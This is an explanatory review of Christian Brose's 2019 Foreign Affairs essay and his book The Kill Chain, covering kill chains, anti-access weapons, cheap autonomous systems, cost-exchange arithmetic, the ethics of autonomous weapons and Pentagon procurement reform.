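# Christian Brose's "The New Revolution in Military Affairs" on AI and US Military Primacy

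## The author, the essay and the idea of a military revolution

"The New Revolution in Military Affairs: War's Sci-Fi Future" is an essay on American defense policy that Christian Brose published in the May/June 2019 issue of Foreign Affairs. Brose argued that the United States was losing its military primacy, or its ability to defeat any rival's forces, because China and Russia had learned to find and destroy the large, expensive, crewed ships and aircraft on which American power depends. He wanted the country to build a different force, made up of many small, cheap, expendable machines that work largely without continuous human control. He thought artificial intelligence and inexpensive sensors made such a force feasible, and that others would benefit if the United States did not adapt.

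### Brose and Anduril

Brose came to the subject through politics. He wrote speeches for Colin Powell and then Condoleezza Rice, secretaries of state under George W. Bush, and spent a year as an editor at the magazine Foreign Policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019), a research institute that appointed him a senior fellow that January. He advised Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, from 2009 to 2014, then spent four years as staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department and which McCain chaired. There he managed the production of four National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defense policy and authorize military spending. He had therefore seen firsthand how the Pentagon and Congress choose weapons, and much of the essay criticizes that process.

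He left the committee in September 2018. Two months later, Defense News' *McCain's staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm Anduril* (2018) reported that he would become head of strategy at Anduril Industries, a one-year-old company that Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality firm Oculus, had started with the investor Trae Stephens. Anduril's main product was then Lattice, which uses artificial intelligence to combine the output of surveillance tools into a live picture of an area. C4ISRNet, which carried the same report, added that the company advertised its sensor towers as cheaper per mile than chain-link fencing.

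Anduril has since moved much further into weapons. By June 2026 Brose was its president and chief strategy officer, and Stassis (2026), in *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*, reported his argument that the company's new factory in Columbus, Ohio, would mass-produce munitions at a fraction of the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Anduril sells the kind of system that Brose recommends, so it stands to gain if the US government takes his advice.

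Brose first made the argument a few months before he changed jobs. According to a note that Foreign Affairs printed with the essay, he adapted it from a paper he gave to the Aspen Strategy Group in August 2018, when he still worked for the Senate. The group is a nonpartisan body of current and former officials, business people and scholars that meets every summer in Colorado. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius quoted the paper in a column from the meeting, *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers*. Brose told the group that the country relied on a small number of expensive, crewed systems that "would have been familiar to Dwight D. Eisenhower", and that it did not lack money. He wrote, "We are playing a losing game," and used the phrase again in the essay.

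Joseph Nye, Condoleezza Rice and Nicholas Burns, who led the group, had already made a similar argument in their introduction to the volume of papers from the meeting, Bitounis and Price's *Technology and National Security* (2019). They wrote that modernization meant shifting from expensive crewed systems to large numbers of smaller, dispersed ones, "unmanned, expendable, and as autonomous as possible". They also complained that less than 1 percent of the defense budget went to science and technology research.

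### What makes a change in warfare a revolution

*The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Brose, 2019) opens with Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and self-taught military expert who published *The Future of War* in 1898. Bloch foresaw that smokeless gunpowder, improved rifles and other new weapons would overturn the accepted ways of fighting. Riflemen could now fire from farther away without smoke revealing their position, so troops who attacked across open ground would die in enormous numbers. The First World War, which began sixteen years later, proved him right about the fighting but wrong in his conclusion that the carnage would be so horrific that war would "become impossible".

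Brose mentions Bloch's mistake in a parenthesis. It probably deserves more room, because Bloch understood the weapons but misjudged what governments would do with them. Brose also predicts both what machines will be able to do and how leaders in Beijing, Moscow and Washington will behave once the machines exist.

Brose defines a revolution in military affairs (RMA) as the emergence of technologies so disruptive that militaries must rethink how, with what and by whom war is waged. An older definition, by the army officer Andrew Krepinevich, is stricter. He wrote a 1992 assessment for the Pentagon, which a think tank published ten years later as Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*. In it, a revolution occurs only when new technology combines with new ways of operating and changes in organization, and the combination fundamentally alters how forces fight.

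Krepinevich's best example is the Second World War. Engines, aircraft and radio had improved everywhere between the wars, but Germany reorganized its land forces to exploit them far better than France, Britain or the Soviet Union did, and France fell in 1940. At sea, both the United States and Japan saw what aircraft carriers could do, so neither gained the dominance that Germany briefly had on land. Krepinevich measured a revolution by the size of the change rather than its speed, since the move from the trenches to mobile armored warfare had taken a generation. As proof of a revolution, he looked for a military event, like the fall of France, that clearly showed the old ways no longer worked.

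By Krepinevich's definition, a military that bought thousands of drones and used them only to do its old work slightly better would not have undergone a revolution. Brose largely agrees. He asks for "a revolution in thinking" and wants defense officials to care more about how the military fights than about what it fights with.

### Five names for one idea

Brose acknowledges that the revolution he describes is not new. He traces it through some four decades and several changes of name, and argues that the basic idea has always been to link sensors to weapons so that forces can find and hit targets much faster.

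The story starts with American worries about Soviet tanks. In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the two sides lost more armor and artillery than the US Army had in Europe, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, and some feared that comparable losses would push NATO into using nuclear weapons early. General William DePuy, who studied the war for the army, concluded, "What can be seen, can be hit." American planners then worked on ways to stop massed armor with guided weapons and long-range sensors. One of these was a 1970s concept called Assault Breaker.

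Soviet officers watched this work with alarm and supplied the theory for it. They used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for guided missiles, wide-area radar and automated command working as one system, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), the think tank that published Krepinevich. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that such systems could increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

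Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked Krepinevich to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. In July 1992 Krepinevich reported that they were, and that the change had only begun. The Gulf War of 1991 had offered a glimpse, but the United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems and had still realized only a fraction of their potential. He expected the key breakthrough to come when the networks that find targets merged with the networks of weapons, or "shooters". He called this a "military-technical revolution". The Pentagon later changed the name to "revolution in military affairs" because too many readers thought it was only about technology.

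"Network-centric warfare" was the late-1990s version of the idea of a military revolution. Its advocates wanted to shift attention from the individual ship or aircraft to the network, and to gain combat power by connecting sensors, decision-makers and shooters so that all share one picture of the battle. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, defines the concept this way and places it at the center of the program that followed.

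Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary from 2001, called that program "transformation". He made his case for it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2002, and *Rumsfeld Says* (Kozaryn, 2002) summarized it as a call for new ways of thinking and fighting as well as new weapons. His favorite example involved little new hardware. In January 2002 he told students how American special forces in Afghanistan rode into battle on horseback, located Taliban positions and radioed them to pilots carrying precision-guided bombs.

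Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, gave the idea its latest name in 2014 with his "third offset strategy". An offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantages. Nuclear weapons served that purpose early in the Cold War, and precision weapons did so later. Work looked to autonomy and artificial intelligence to do the same against China and Russia.

Brose gives several reasons why so much talk produced so little change. The long wars after 2001 discredited the idea of a future revolution, and cuts in defense spending after 2011 damaged it further. The Pentagon spent hundreds of billions of dollars on newer versions of old weapons, or on designs that depended on inventions that never arrived. And for almost three decades the United States fought weak opponents, who never exposed how slow its networks were.

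Brose blames these failures partly on a set of interests. He quotes former defense secretary Robert Gates on how the services, their contractors, lobbyists and members of Congress join to protect programs that run for years or decades, and he borrows McCain's name for them, the "military-industrial-congressional complex". He also blames a failure of imagination, because American leaders did not believe anyone could displace them.

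The part about interests has independent support. The Wilson Quarterly's *Transforming the Pentagon* records that the scholar Eliot Cohen was already blaming entrenched services, stubborn bureaucracies and the makers of costly traditional weapons in 2002. The part about money is weaker, because Brose lists spending cuts among the causes and then writes a few paragraphs later that insufficient spending is not the problem. The two statements are compatible if what the military bought mattered more than the size of its budget, which is clearly what he believes. Krepinevich also expected the change to take ten or twenty years from 1992, so slow progress in the 1990s did not prove that it had failed.

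### The kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to acting on it. Brose describes these steps as detecting, targeting and striking in the essay, and as understanding, deciding and acting in his later book. A battle network is the set of sensors, decision-makers and weapons that together carry out kill chains.

For example, a truck carrying a ballistic missile might leave its hiding place to fire, and a drone's camera might pick it up. An analyst, perhaps on another continent, has to recognize the truck as a missile launcher and determine its coordinates. An officer decides whether to attack and chooses a weapon within reach, such as a fighter aircraft. The pilot receives the coordinates, flies into range and fires. Someone then checks whether the shot hit.

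If the drone, the command post and the aircraft can exchange data, the coordinates appear in the cockpit as soon as the officer approves the attack. When each uses its own data format, the analyst has to read the coordinates out over a radio or type them into a chat window, and someone else enters them by hand into another computer. Suppose the truck stays in the open for ten minutes, and that recognizing it, deciding and firing take three minutes each. A connected force hits it with a minute to spare. If copying and checking add five minutes, the truck is gone before the weapon lands, and the search has to start again.

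American forces faced a real version of this problem in 1991. Krepinevich noted their limited ability to hit Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and judged that the United States was far from realizing its potential to get the most useful information quickly to the people who needed it. Brose thinks the weakness persists because the Pentagon buys drones, aircraft and command systems as separate products and gives too little thought to the chain they should form. He adds that a supposedly unmanned system still ties up dozens of people, who control it from a distance, keep it in repair and sort through what its sensors record.

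Brose's example of a faster kill chain comes from Ukraine. He writes that since 2014 Russia had cut the time between its spotter drones detecting Ukrainian forces and its precision rocket artillery destroying them to "mere minutes". He calls this a harbinger of a "much nastier future battlefield". He names no battle and gives no more exact figure, so the example only illustrates his point. Nothing in his account involves artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons; the Russians saved time by connecting drones to rocket launchers. The example is therefore good evidence for the value of fast kill chains over the short distances of a land war, but weaker evidence that swarms of intelligent machines will dominate a war across an ocean.

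### Platforms and A2/AD

A platform is a vehicle that carries sensors and weapons, such as a ship, an aircraft or a tank. Brose criticizes what defense writers call legacy platforms, which are long-established types that are usually large, expensive and crewed. His usual examples are the aircraft carrier and the F-35 fighter. He objects to treating modernization as replacing each platform with a better one of the same type. He thinks the Pentagon should decide what result it wants, such as control of the seas, and then buy whatever combination of systems achieves it fastest.

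He worries about legacy platforms because of anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. The term covers sensors and long-range weapons used to keep an opponent's forces out of a region (anti-access) or to stop them operating freely once inside (area denial). China's DF-21 and DF-26 ballistic missiles, whose warheads can home in on a target, are well-known examples. *The Future of the Aircraft Carrier and the Carrier Air Wing* (O'Hanlon, 2018) lists them first, followed closely by quiet attack submarines, among the threats that lead some analysts to consider the carrier obsolete.

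At the Brookings Institution's May 2020 webinar *The Future of High-Tech Warfare*, Brose listed long-range sensors, cruise and hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons among anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) systems. He stressed China's ability to strike American bases in Asia, which US planners had long treated as safe places to assemble an army. He said the United States had assumed that it could start fighting six months after an act of aggression, at a time of its choosing. The Gulf War went roughly that way, but an opponent with A2/AD weapons would not allow such a delay.

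A2/AD is also a battle network. To sink a carrier, China has to detect it, track it as it moves and pass its position to a missile in time to hit it. Soviet theorists called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex, and the United States, which first built the parts for one, is now the target. Prices also favor the side firing the missiles. In Brose's summary, America's rivals are fielding large quantities of multimillion-dollar weapons to destroy its multibillion-dollar military systems.

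## How the essay argues that cheap autonomous systems will defeat large platforms

Brose thinks new technology will change how people fight wars but not what war is. Militaries will still have to move, shoot and communicate, as recruits learn in basic training. He goes through these tasks in order and argues that each is becoming harder for large crewed platforms and easier for small, cheap machines.

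### Moving

Attackers try to get close without being seen, while defenders try to find them and keep them out. Brose expects defenders to gain the advantage because sensors have become cheap. His best evidence is satellites, which were large and expensive when high launch costs led engineers to build each one to last for decades. Cheaper launches let companies mass-produce satellites and replace them after a few years. Companies already had hundreds of small satellites in orbit in 2019, and he expected thousands soon. He concludes that stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect on radar, "is living on borrowed time".

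Brose also notes that the data from networked devices was on course to triple between 2016 and 2021. This figure barely supports his argument, since most of those devices will never be near a warship. The satellites matter more, although an aircraft carrier can travel more than 50 kilometers in the hour after one photographs it. Clouds block ordinary cameras, and neither cameras nor radar in orbit can follow a submarine deep under water. His claim that hiding will become difficult "if not impossible" therefore fits surface ships much better than submarines.

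Brose also predicts the return of mass, or strength in numbers, after decades in which militaries preferred a few excellent machines to many ordinary ones. Vessels that steer themselves need no bunks, galleys or life rafts, so they can be smaller and cheaper, and a navy can buy more of them. He imagines dozens of autonomous vessels in place of one destroyer, each resembling a missile barge and ready to fire as targets appear. They would need no food and less fuel, and 3-D printers near the front would make complicated parts on demand.

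Small machines carry little fuel, and a war with China would be fought over thousands of kilometers of ocean. Brose relies on future advances in energy storage and propulsion to give these machines enough range.

### Shooting

Brose mentions lasers and high-powered microwaves, but he expects the largest gain in shooting speed to come from software that shortens the time between identifying a target and attacking it. In the missile truck example, a program that recognizes the launcher in a few seconds would save nearly all of the analyst's three minutes. If the program also proposes a weapon within range, the officer only has to approve it.

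Brose also writes that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and space-based weapons will eventually hit targets anywhere in the world "nearly instantly". This is an exaggeration, at least for the missiles. At about 6,000 kilometers an hour, a missile needs half an hour to cover the 3,000 kilometers or so from China to Guam, the American island base in the western Pacific. A carrier could sail more than 25 kilometers in that time. Runways, ports and fuel depots can't move, so his warning that there will be "no rear areas or safe havens anymore" is most convincing for fixed bases.

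### Communicating

Military networks usually send what sensors collect to a headquarters, where people interpret it and issue orders. An opponent who destroys or jams the headquarters cuts off everyone else. Brose wants each machine to process its own information. A drone that can recognize a tank can send nearby machines a short message with the tank's position instead of streaming video to an analyst. This gives the opponent less to jam, and the other machines can carry on if some are lost.

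Autonomy also lets a force operate more machines with the same number of people. To use invented numbers, if each drone needs 30 people to fly it, maintain it and study its pictures, a unit of 3,000 people can operate 100 drones. If software does most of the flying and watching, and each drone needs only three people, the same unit can operate 1,000. Brose writes that one person will be able to run large numbers of machines "single-handedly". This may become true of controlling them, but someone still has to repair, fuel and load them.

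As a preview of how many autonomous machines could be controlled at once, Brose cites the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, where 1,218 lighted drones formed pictures in the night sky. He asks readers to imagine similar machines overwhelming an aircraft carrier. The display showed that a computer can coordinate more than a thousand small aircraft. But finding and disabling a moving warship is much harder, because drones in a light show follow a program written in advance, fly close to where they took off, and don't face anyone trying to jam them or shoot them down.

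### What existed and what he forecast

Brose moves quickly between machines already in use and machines not yet built. The table separates them by their status in 2019, by his account.

| Task | In use or under development in 2019 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Hundreds of small commercial satellites; programs for cheap autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles | Thousands of satellites; quantum sensors; spacecraft that refuel and maneuver in orbit |
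| Shooting | Russian drones finding targets for rocket artillery; cyberattacks and jamming | Accurate autonomous swarms; near-instant strikes at any distance; orbital weapons |
| Communicating | Drone light shows; control of artificial limbs, and even of unmanned aircraft, by neural signals | One person directing a combat swarm, perhaps by thought; quantum computers and unbreakable encryption |

The quantum sensors would use the odd behavior of subatomic particles to detect the air or water that aircraft and submarines displace. Brose says they are "many years off" but that once they arrive "there will be nowhere to hide". By contrast, he writes that much of the technology for refueling, building and fighting in orbit already exists.

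Most of Brose's argument holds without the exotic technologies. It requires sensors that can find large ships and bases, missiles that can hit them, and software that lets small machines work with little supervision. The exception is his claim about submarines, which depends heavily on a sensor that did not exist when he wrote.

### Four assumptions behind American planning

Since the Cold War, Brose argues, American plans for fighting regional powers have rested on four assumptions:

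- US forces can move into position unimpeded and start fighting when they choose.
- They will operate in permissive environments, where no opponent can contest their movement.
- Their quality will overcome an opponent's larger numbers.
- They will suffer few losses.

The assumptions suited the wars of the period. Brose writes that stealth aircraft flew "right into downtown Belgrade or Baghdad", although Serbian forces shot one down in 1999. He thinks this experience led the military to buy machines that approach unseen, fire a few very accurate shots and depend on almost undefended satellites and supply lines.

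China's A2/AD weapons first threaten the assumption that US forces can move freely. In his later book, which the Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America’s military status as top dog* quotes, Brose writes that many of the ships and aircraft needed for a war with China would be thousands of miles away when it began. They and the defenseless cargo ships carrying their supplies would come under attack throughout a journey of several weeks.

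Lasers, jammers and missiles would also disable satellites and leave many American units "deaf, dumb, and blind". Brose says less about Russia, but its long-range air-defense missiles would pose a similar problem for aircraft coming to help NATO members on the Baltic.

Large salvos can overcome superior quality. If a destroyer carries 90 interceptor missiles and every one hits, the 91st incoming missile still gets through. The assumption about losses then fails too, because a shipyard needs years to replace a carrier or a destroyer. A country with few ships might have to fight the rest of the war without the ones it loses in the first week.

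Brose cites a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which concluded that US forces could plausibly lose their next war. He also quotes General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that year that the country would lose its advantage in quality and quantity within a few years unless it changed course. These statements support Brose's view that the US military's position is serious, but they don't show whether swarms of cheap machines are the solution, and they could also be used to argue for more conventional ships and aircraft.

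### From the battlefield to deterrence

Brose worries most that the United States could lose its primacy without a war. If leaders in Beijing or Moscow believe they might defeat the United States, he argues, they will take greater risks. Allies will then doubt that Washington would send forces to defend the Baltic states, Taiwan or Japan. China and Russia can exploit that doubt through economic pressure, diplomatic threats and political meddling, and gradually turn their neighborhoods into spheres of influence. To make this point, he quotes the ancient Chinese strategist Sun-tzu on the wish to "win without fighting".

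The reasoning is plausible, but deterring rivals and reassuring allies depend on more than the military balance, so better weapons would help only partly. A government that thinks it could win may still hold back because war would take lives and disrupt trade, or because it fears nuclear escalation, which Brose leaves out of the argument. Allies also judge American promises by what presidents say and do.

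### The force Brose proposes

Brose wants planners to reverse their old assumptions and expect that US forces will fight advanced opponents, probably be detected, and lose many machines. He would build the force from large numbers of small systems that are cheap enough to lose, and spread them over a wide area so that an opponent can't concentrate on a few big targets. The systems should have no crews and be autonomous "to the extent that is ethically acceptable", because keeping people alive inside a machine costs money and nobody wants to lose a crew.

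Software would matter more than hardware in such a force. Brose complains that the US military treats its data "like engine exhaust" while China stockpiles data to power the intelligent weapons it plans to build.

Brose concedes that none of the autonomous systems under development in 2019 was as capable as the F-35 or the Virginia-class submarine, although each cost a small fraction as much. He also concedes that autonomous systems might rely on older platforms, including aircraft carriers, "for some time to come".

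In reply to the first point, Brose argues that the price of one legacy system could buy dozens of autonomous ones that "add up to a superior capability". This is true of some abilities, since forty drones can watch more sea and carry more missiles than one. But adding drones does not extend their range, so forty that can each fly 500 kilometers still cannot reach a target 2,000 kilometers away. A flotilla of small surface vessels also would not equal a submarine whose main strength is staying hidden.

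The second concession may be more awkward for Brose. If a carrier has to bring the small machines within range, an opponent can stop hundreds of them by sinking the carrier or keeping it at a distance. The new force would have the same weakness he wants to remove. Aircraft and vessels that can cross the ocean on their own avoid this problem, but they are larger and more expensive, and a country can tolerate losing fewer of them.

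### The arithmetic of cost exchange

Cost exchange compares what an opponent spends to destroy a system with what it costs to replace that system. Brose says that to win a long war, the United States must be able to replace its systems with less time and money than its opponent needs to destroy them. He gives no figures, so the prices below are invented to illustrate the money part of this condition. They assume that each missile costs $5 million.

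| Target | Cost to replace | Missiles needed | Attacker's cost | Attacker's cost as share of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | $2 billion | 20 | $100 million | 5% |
| Autonomous vessel | $20 million | 2 | $10 million | 50% |
| Cheaper autonomous vessel | $8 million | 2 | $10 million | 125% |

To meet Brose's condition, a vessel has to cost less than the missiles that sink it, and only the $8 million vessel does. The $20 million vessel costs a hundredth as much as the destroyer, but still twice as much as the missiles that sink it.

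The $20 million vessel is still a large improvement on the destroyer. The navy could buy 100 of them for the price of one destroyer, and sinking them all would take 200 missiles, or $1 billion. That is ten times what the attacker would spend to sink the destroyer. A force can therefore gain from smaller vessels well before it reaches the point where Brose says it wins.

The calculation leaves out much of what a navy pays for. An $8 million vessel might lack a destroyer's ocean-crossing range, powerful radar and room for dozens of missiles. It also needs a port, fuel, mechanics and a communications network. If support adds $4 million to the cost of replacing each vessel, bringing it to $12 million, the attacker's share falls to 83 percent and the vessel no longer meets the condition.

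An opponent can also use a cheaper weapon than a $5 million missile against a small boat. If two drones at $500,000 each can sink the $8 million boat, the attacker spends only 12.5 percent of the boat's price and regains the advantage. Armor or interceptors might stop the drones, but they would make the boat more expensive. An attacker who builds missiles in weeks can also outlast a shipyard that needs a year for each boat.

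Brose himself warns in his book *The Kill Chain* that a large number of cheaper systems will still be expensive in total, according to T. X. Hammes (2021). Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, reviewed the book for the university's journal, *PRISM*.

### How autonomous the weapons should be

Brose calls the ethical concerns about autonomous weapons serious, but he objects to treating them as a choice between human and machine control. The leaders of the Aspen Strategy Group noted in the volume edited by Bitounis and Price that the US military already deploys highly autonomous systems.

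Brose thinks existing law and practice can answer many of the remaining questions. He gives the example of "areas of active hostilities", limited geographic areas where the United States sets a lower threshold for using violence. A government could perhaps let machines choose targets in a stretch of sea where two fleets are fighting and require human approval everywhere else. This would help decide where to use an autonomous weapon, but it would leave open whether the weapon can recognize a fishing boat or a soldier trying to surrender.

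He also expects machines to make some of these judgments better than people do. He writes that they will probably become better than "a scared 19-year-old" at telling a tank from another vehicle, and that people will have more time for moral decisions if machines take over routine work. China and Russia are going ahead with fewer scruples, so he sees a greater danger in Americans moving too slowly and trusting machines too little.

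According to Hammes's summary of the book, Brose proposes trusting an autonomous weapon if it decides better than humans do under the stress of combat, even if it decides imperfectly. American University's *Book Review* adds that Brose wants commanders to train and test the machines, which would then act only within limits the commanders set.

The standard has some merit, because soldiers make terrible mistakes and banning imperfect machines could leave worse decisions in place. But an average can hide how machines fail. A fault in shared software can make a thousand drones misjudge the same kind of vehicle on the same afternoon, whereas a frightened soldier misjudges only one. An opponent who discovers the fault can also trigger it deliberately.

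Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, centered an essay in the same issue of Foreign Affairs on this unreliability. In *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019), he argues that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", rather than that it will fall behind in AI. Suppose a government is building a program that can break into an enemy's networks unnoticed. If it fears that a rival has nearly finished a similar program, it may cut testing short, and the rival may do the same out of the same fear, even if neither is close to success.

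Scharre's examples are relevant to the comparison with the 19-year-old because they include mistakes a human would not make. Researchers made a plastic turtle with swirls in its shell that an image-recognition system identified as a rifle. Others stuck small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed-limit sign. Ordinary military software can also fail unexpectedly. The first time F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed.

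Like Brose, Scharre expects AI to manage swarms far better than people could by hand, and he takes China's progress seriously. But he also wants more money for safety research, teams that test systems by attacking them before they enter service, and talks with Beijing and Moscow about uses that carry unacceptable risks. Brose's essay doesn't discuss testing. Scharre has the better argument about weapons that choose their own targets, because rushing to field a swarm isn't worthwhile if an opponent can fool it with paint. Brose's impatience is easier to defend for drones that carry supplies or watch a strait, where mistakes do less harm.

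Scharre kept to this view in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He denied that an AI arms race exists but warned that belief in one could still lead militaries to neglect testing. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a total ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic, and instead recommended "circuit breakers", similar to the rules that halt stock trading in a sudden crash. He has also come to share much of Brose's premise, writing that American technological dominance is waning as drones and AI spread to smaller states and armed groups (Scharre 2026).

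Many governments do not share Brose's confidence in existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (June 2026), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, urged states to negotiate a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

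About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. All 128 members have to accept the final text, so any member that builds these weapons can block it.

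## What The Kill Chain adds and how defense readers received it

Brose doubted that the Pentagon would build the force he wanted. In the essay, he called the odds of failure "unsettlingly high" and blamed the way the government buys weapons more than any ethical objection to autonomy. The services plan their budgets five years at a time, so when someone proposes a cheap drone, they have already committed the money to older programs, which McCain's "military-industrial-congressional complex" is ready to defend.

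Brose expected the resistance to grow as the technology improved. Pilots and aircraft makers can welcome a drone that scouts for a fighter squadron, but one that could replace the squadron would threaten the pilots' careers, the manufacturer's sales and its factory jobs. He compared defense contractors facing that threat to taxi companies competing with Uber. He therefore saw early enthusiasm for autonomous systems as weak evidence that the Pentagon would buy them in large numbers.

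In April 2020 Brose expanded the argument into a book, *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare*. The book adds many more examples of this resistance, a set of remedies, and a more modest aim for the US military.

### Slow purchases and unused authority

One of Brose's examples is a pistol that the Defense Department spent two years and $17 million testing. Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon's chief financial officer from 2001 to 2004, repeats the example in his National Interest review of the book, *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III*. In a review for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Justin Lynch recounts that General Mark Milley, then the army's top officer, publicly criticized the process but seemed unable to speed it up.

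In another example, Brose wrote that an Nvidia computer for self-driving cars had 800 times the computing power of the F-35. Nvidia is known for its graphics processors for video games, and its car computer performed 320 trillion operations per second. The ratio is a crude measure, because car computers mostly do the simple arithmetic that neural networks need, while a fighter's computers also have to run its radar and weapons reliably in flight. But a car with such a computer can already interpret its camera images on the spot, as Brose wants weapons to do. According to Zakheim, Nvidia wanted Pentagon business but had none because the department had no consistent way of dealing with companies other than its usual suppliers.

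Brose thinks officials already have the legal power to move faster, but he writes that the people who would have to answer for the risks "rarely use the authorities they have". A program manager usually moves on after two or three years and has more to lose from a visible mistake than to gain from finishing early.

Zakheim's experience only partly supports this. In late 2001 he moved less than $100 million to a weapon for attacking caves that had been stuck in a research agency for years, and troops in Afghanistan were using it by the following spring. Around the same time he funded a hypersonic weapon, and two decades later the US military still had none in service. A senior official can evidently get a stalled weapon into use if it nearly works, but money doesn't guarantee that a less mature one will succeed.

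Officials also have less freedom than Brose's complaint suggests. Brose himself notes that Congress lets the department shift less than 1 percent of its budget between accounts. Larger changes of plan need permission from several committees, according to Yasuhiro Sakata (2021), a Japanese air force colonel who summarized the book for his service's research journal.

### Contests to solve military problems

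Brose would start with a specific military problem and put a senior leader in charge of it for years. At a Hudson Institute event in May 2020, he gave the example of defending American bases near China against large numbers of incoming weapons. The Pentagon normally tries to predict its needs many years ahead and then orders a system to match. Brose would state only the result he wanted ("I don't care how I do that," he said) and invite government laboratories, the services, contractors and start-ups to compete.

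In a hypothetical contest, one team's interceptors keep a runway open for 30 of the first 48 hours of an attack. A rival team's decoys and quick-drying concrete keep it open for 40 hours at half the price. The second team wins, even though the Pentagon hadn't thought to ask for concrete. The Pentagon then has to buy the winning solution in quantity, and the losers can try again the next year. For weapons and sensors, the judges would assess how much faster, more accurate and more effective the new system makes a kill chain. Brose accepts that yearly contests won't work for very large purchases such as aircraft carriers.

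The promise to buy matters because companies have little reason to spend their own money on weapons that the Pentagon may never order. Brose would also let successful companies earn more. He complained that the government would rather pay $1 billion for a product with a 2.5 percent profit margin than $400 million for one with a 20 percent margin. In that example, choosing the cheaper product would raise the maker's profit from $25 million to $80 million and save taxpayers $600 million.

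Brose would set aside about 5 percent of the defense budget for innovation, which Hammes puts at almost $40 billion. If an autonomous vessel cost $20 million, a hypothetical price, that would buy about 2,000 a year, with nothing left to develop or operate them. Michael O'Hanlon, who moderated the Brookings Institution webinar, asked how such a small shift could produce a revolution. Brose answered that the transition would be long and that he didn't know the right answers in advance. He complained that new projects had to fight over the "table scraps" left after everything else was funded.

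Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, found even 5 percent almost "mind boggling". Near the end of the Obama administration, she had considered moving perhaps 2 percent a huge win. Although 5 percent is modest for a plan to remake the military, it is very ambitious by the standards of Pentagon budgeting.

Brose's model is the 1950s missile program. President Eisenhower's administration put General Bernard Schriever in charge of developing long-range ballistic missiles and let him push ahead despite test failures and bureaucratic opposition. Schriever finished in five years. Brose writes that "this was how America acted when it was serious". Zakheim adds the case of Wayne Meyer, who took over the navy's Aegis air-defense program as a captain and was still leading it as a two-star admiral.

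These cases show what a capable leader can do with steady funding and enough time. But Schriever's task was simpler in one respect, because everyone could see whether a missile reached its target. Brose wants many systems from different services to exchange data and complete a kill chain together, so no program manager can succeed alone. At Brookings he also said that regional commanders have to plan for a war with China while the services decide what to buy for it, and that he was still thinking about how to fix this.

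### Defense without dominance

In the essay, Brose warned that upgrading old systems would not let the US military "regain superiority over its rivals". He wanted swarms that would "dominate all domains" and, if deterrence failed, keep fighting until the United States won by attrition. In the book's chapter "Defense Without Dominance", he wanted only to deny China military dominance in Asia. He told the Brookings audience that American primacy would not return to what it had been 20 years earlier.

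Denying an opponent control of an area is easier than taking control of it. To conquer Taiwan, China would have to carry an army across more than 100 kilometers of water and keep it supplied. The United States and its allies could prevent this by sinking enough of the transports, in effect using A2/AD against China, even if Chinese missiles kept American carriers out of the same waters. Cheap missiles and short-range drones suit this aim much better than the essay's aim of winning control on the far side of an ocean, because they can be based on nearby islands and don't have to make the crossing.

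According to Sakata's summary, the military would have to adopt a defensive mindset, give up some of its global missions and prepare for conventional attacks on the United States itself. Washington would also have to consider giving allies the offensive weapons it has long withheld. At Brookings, Brose said he would like to see whether trading "a carrier or two" for large numbers of ground-based missiles would work better against a real opponent.

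Hammes concludes from the book that the United States could expect only parity with China, which would be enough for deterrence. If primacy means the ability to defeat any rival, Brose is giving it up in the western Pacific. The United States could have the world's strongest military overall and still be unable to control the sea near China.

Frank Rose, another Brookings panelist, asked whether a country that had lost its conventional superiority should rely more on nuclear weapons. Brose said no, because any dispute might then have to escalate to the brink of nuclear war, and "that's not a world I want to live in". His answer doesn't address what China would do with its own nuclear weapons if it were losing.

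### The war games against China

The most quoted claim in *The Kill Chain* comes from its introduction, where Brose writes that over the previous decade the United States had fought China in war games and "lost almost every single time". Ignatius put the line near the top of his 2020 Washington Post column, *Think we have military primacy over China?* Sakata points out that Brose gives no details of the games, so readers can't tell how many there were, what the players assumed or what counted as a loss.

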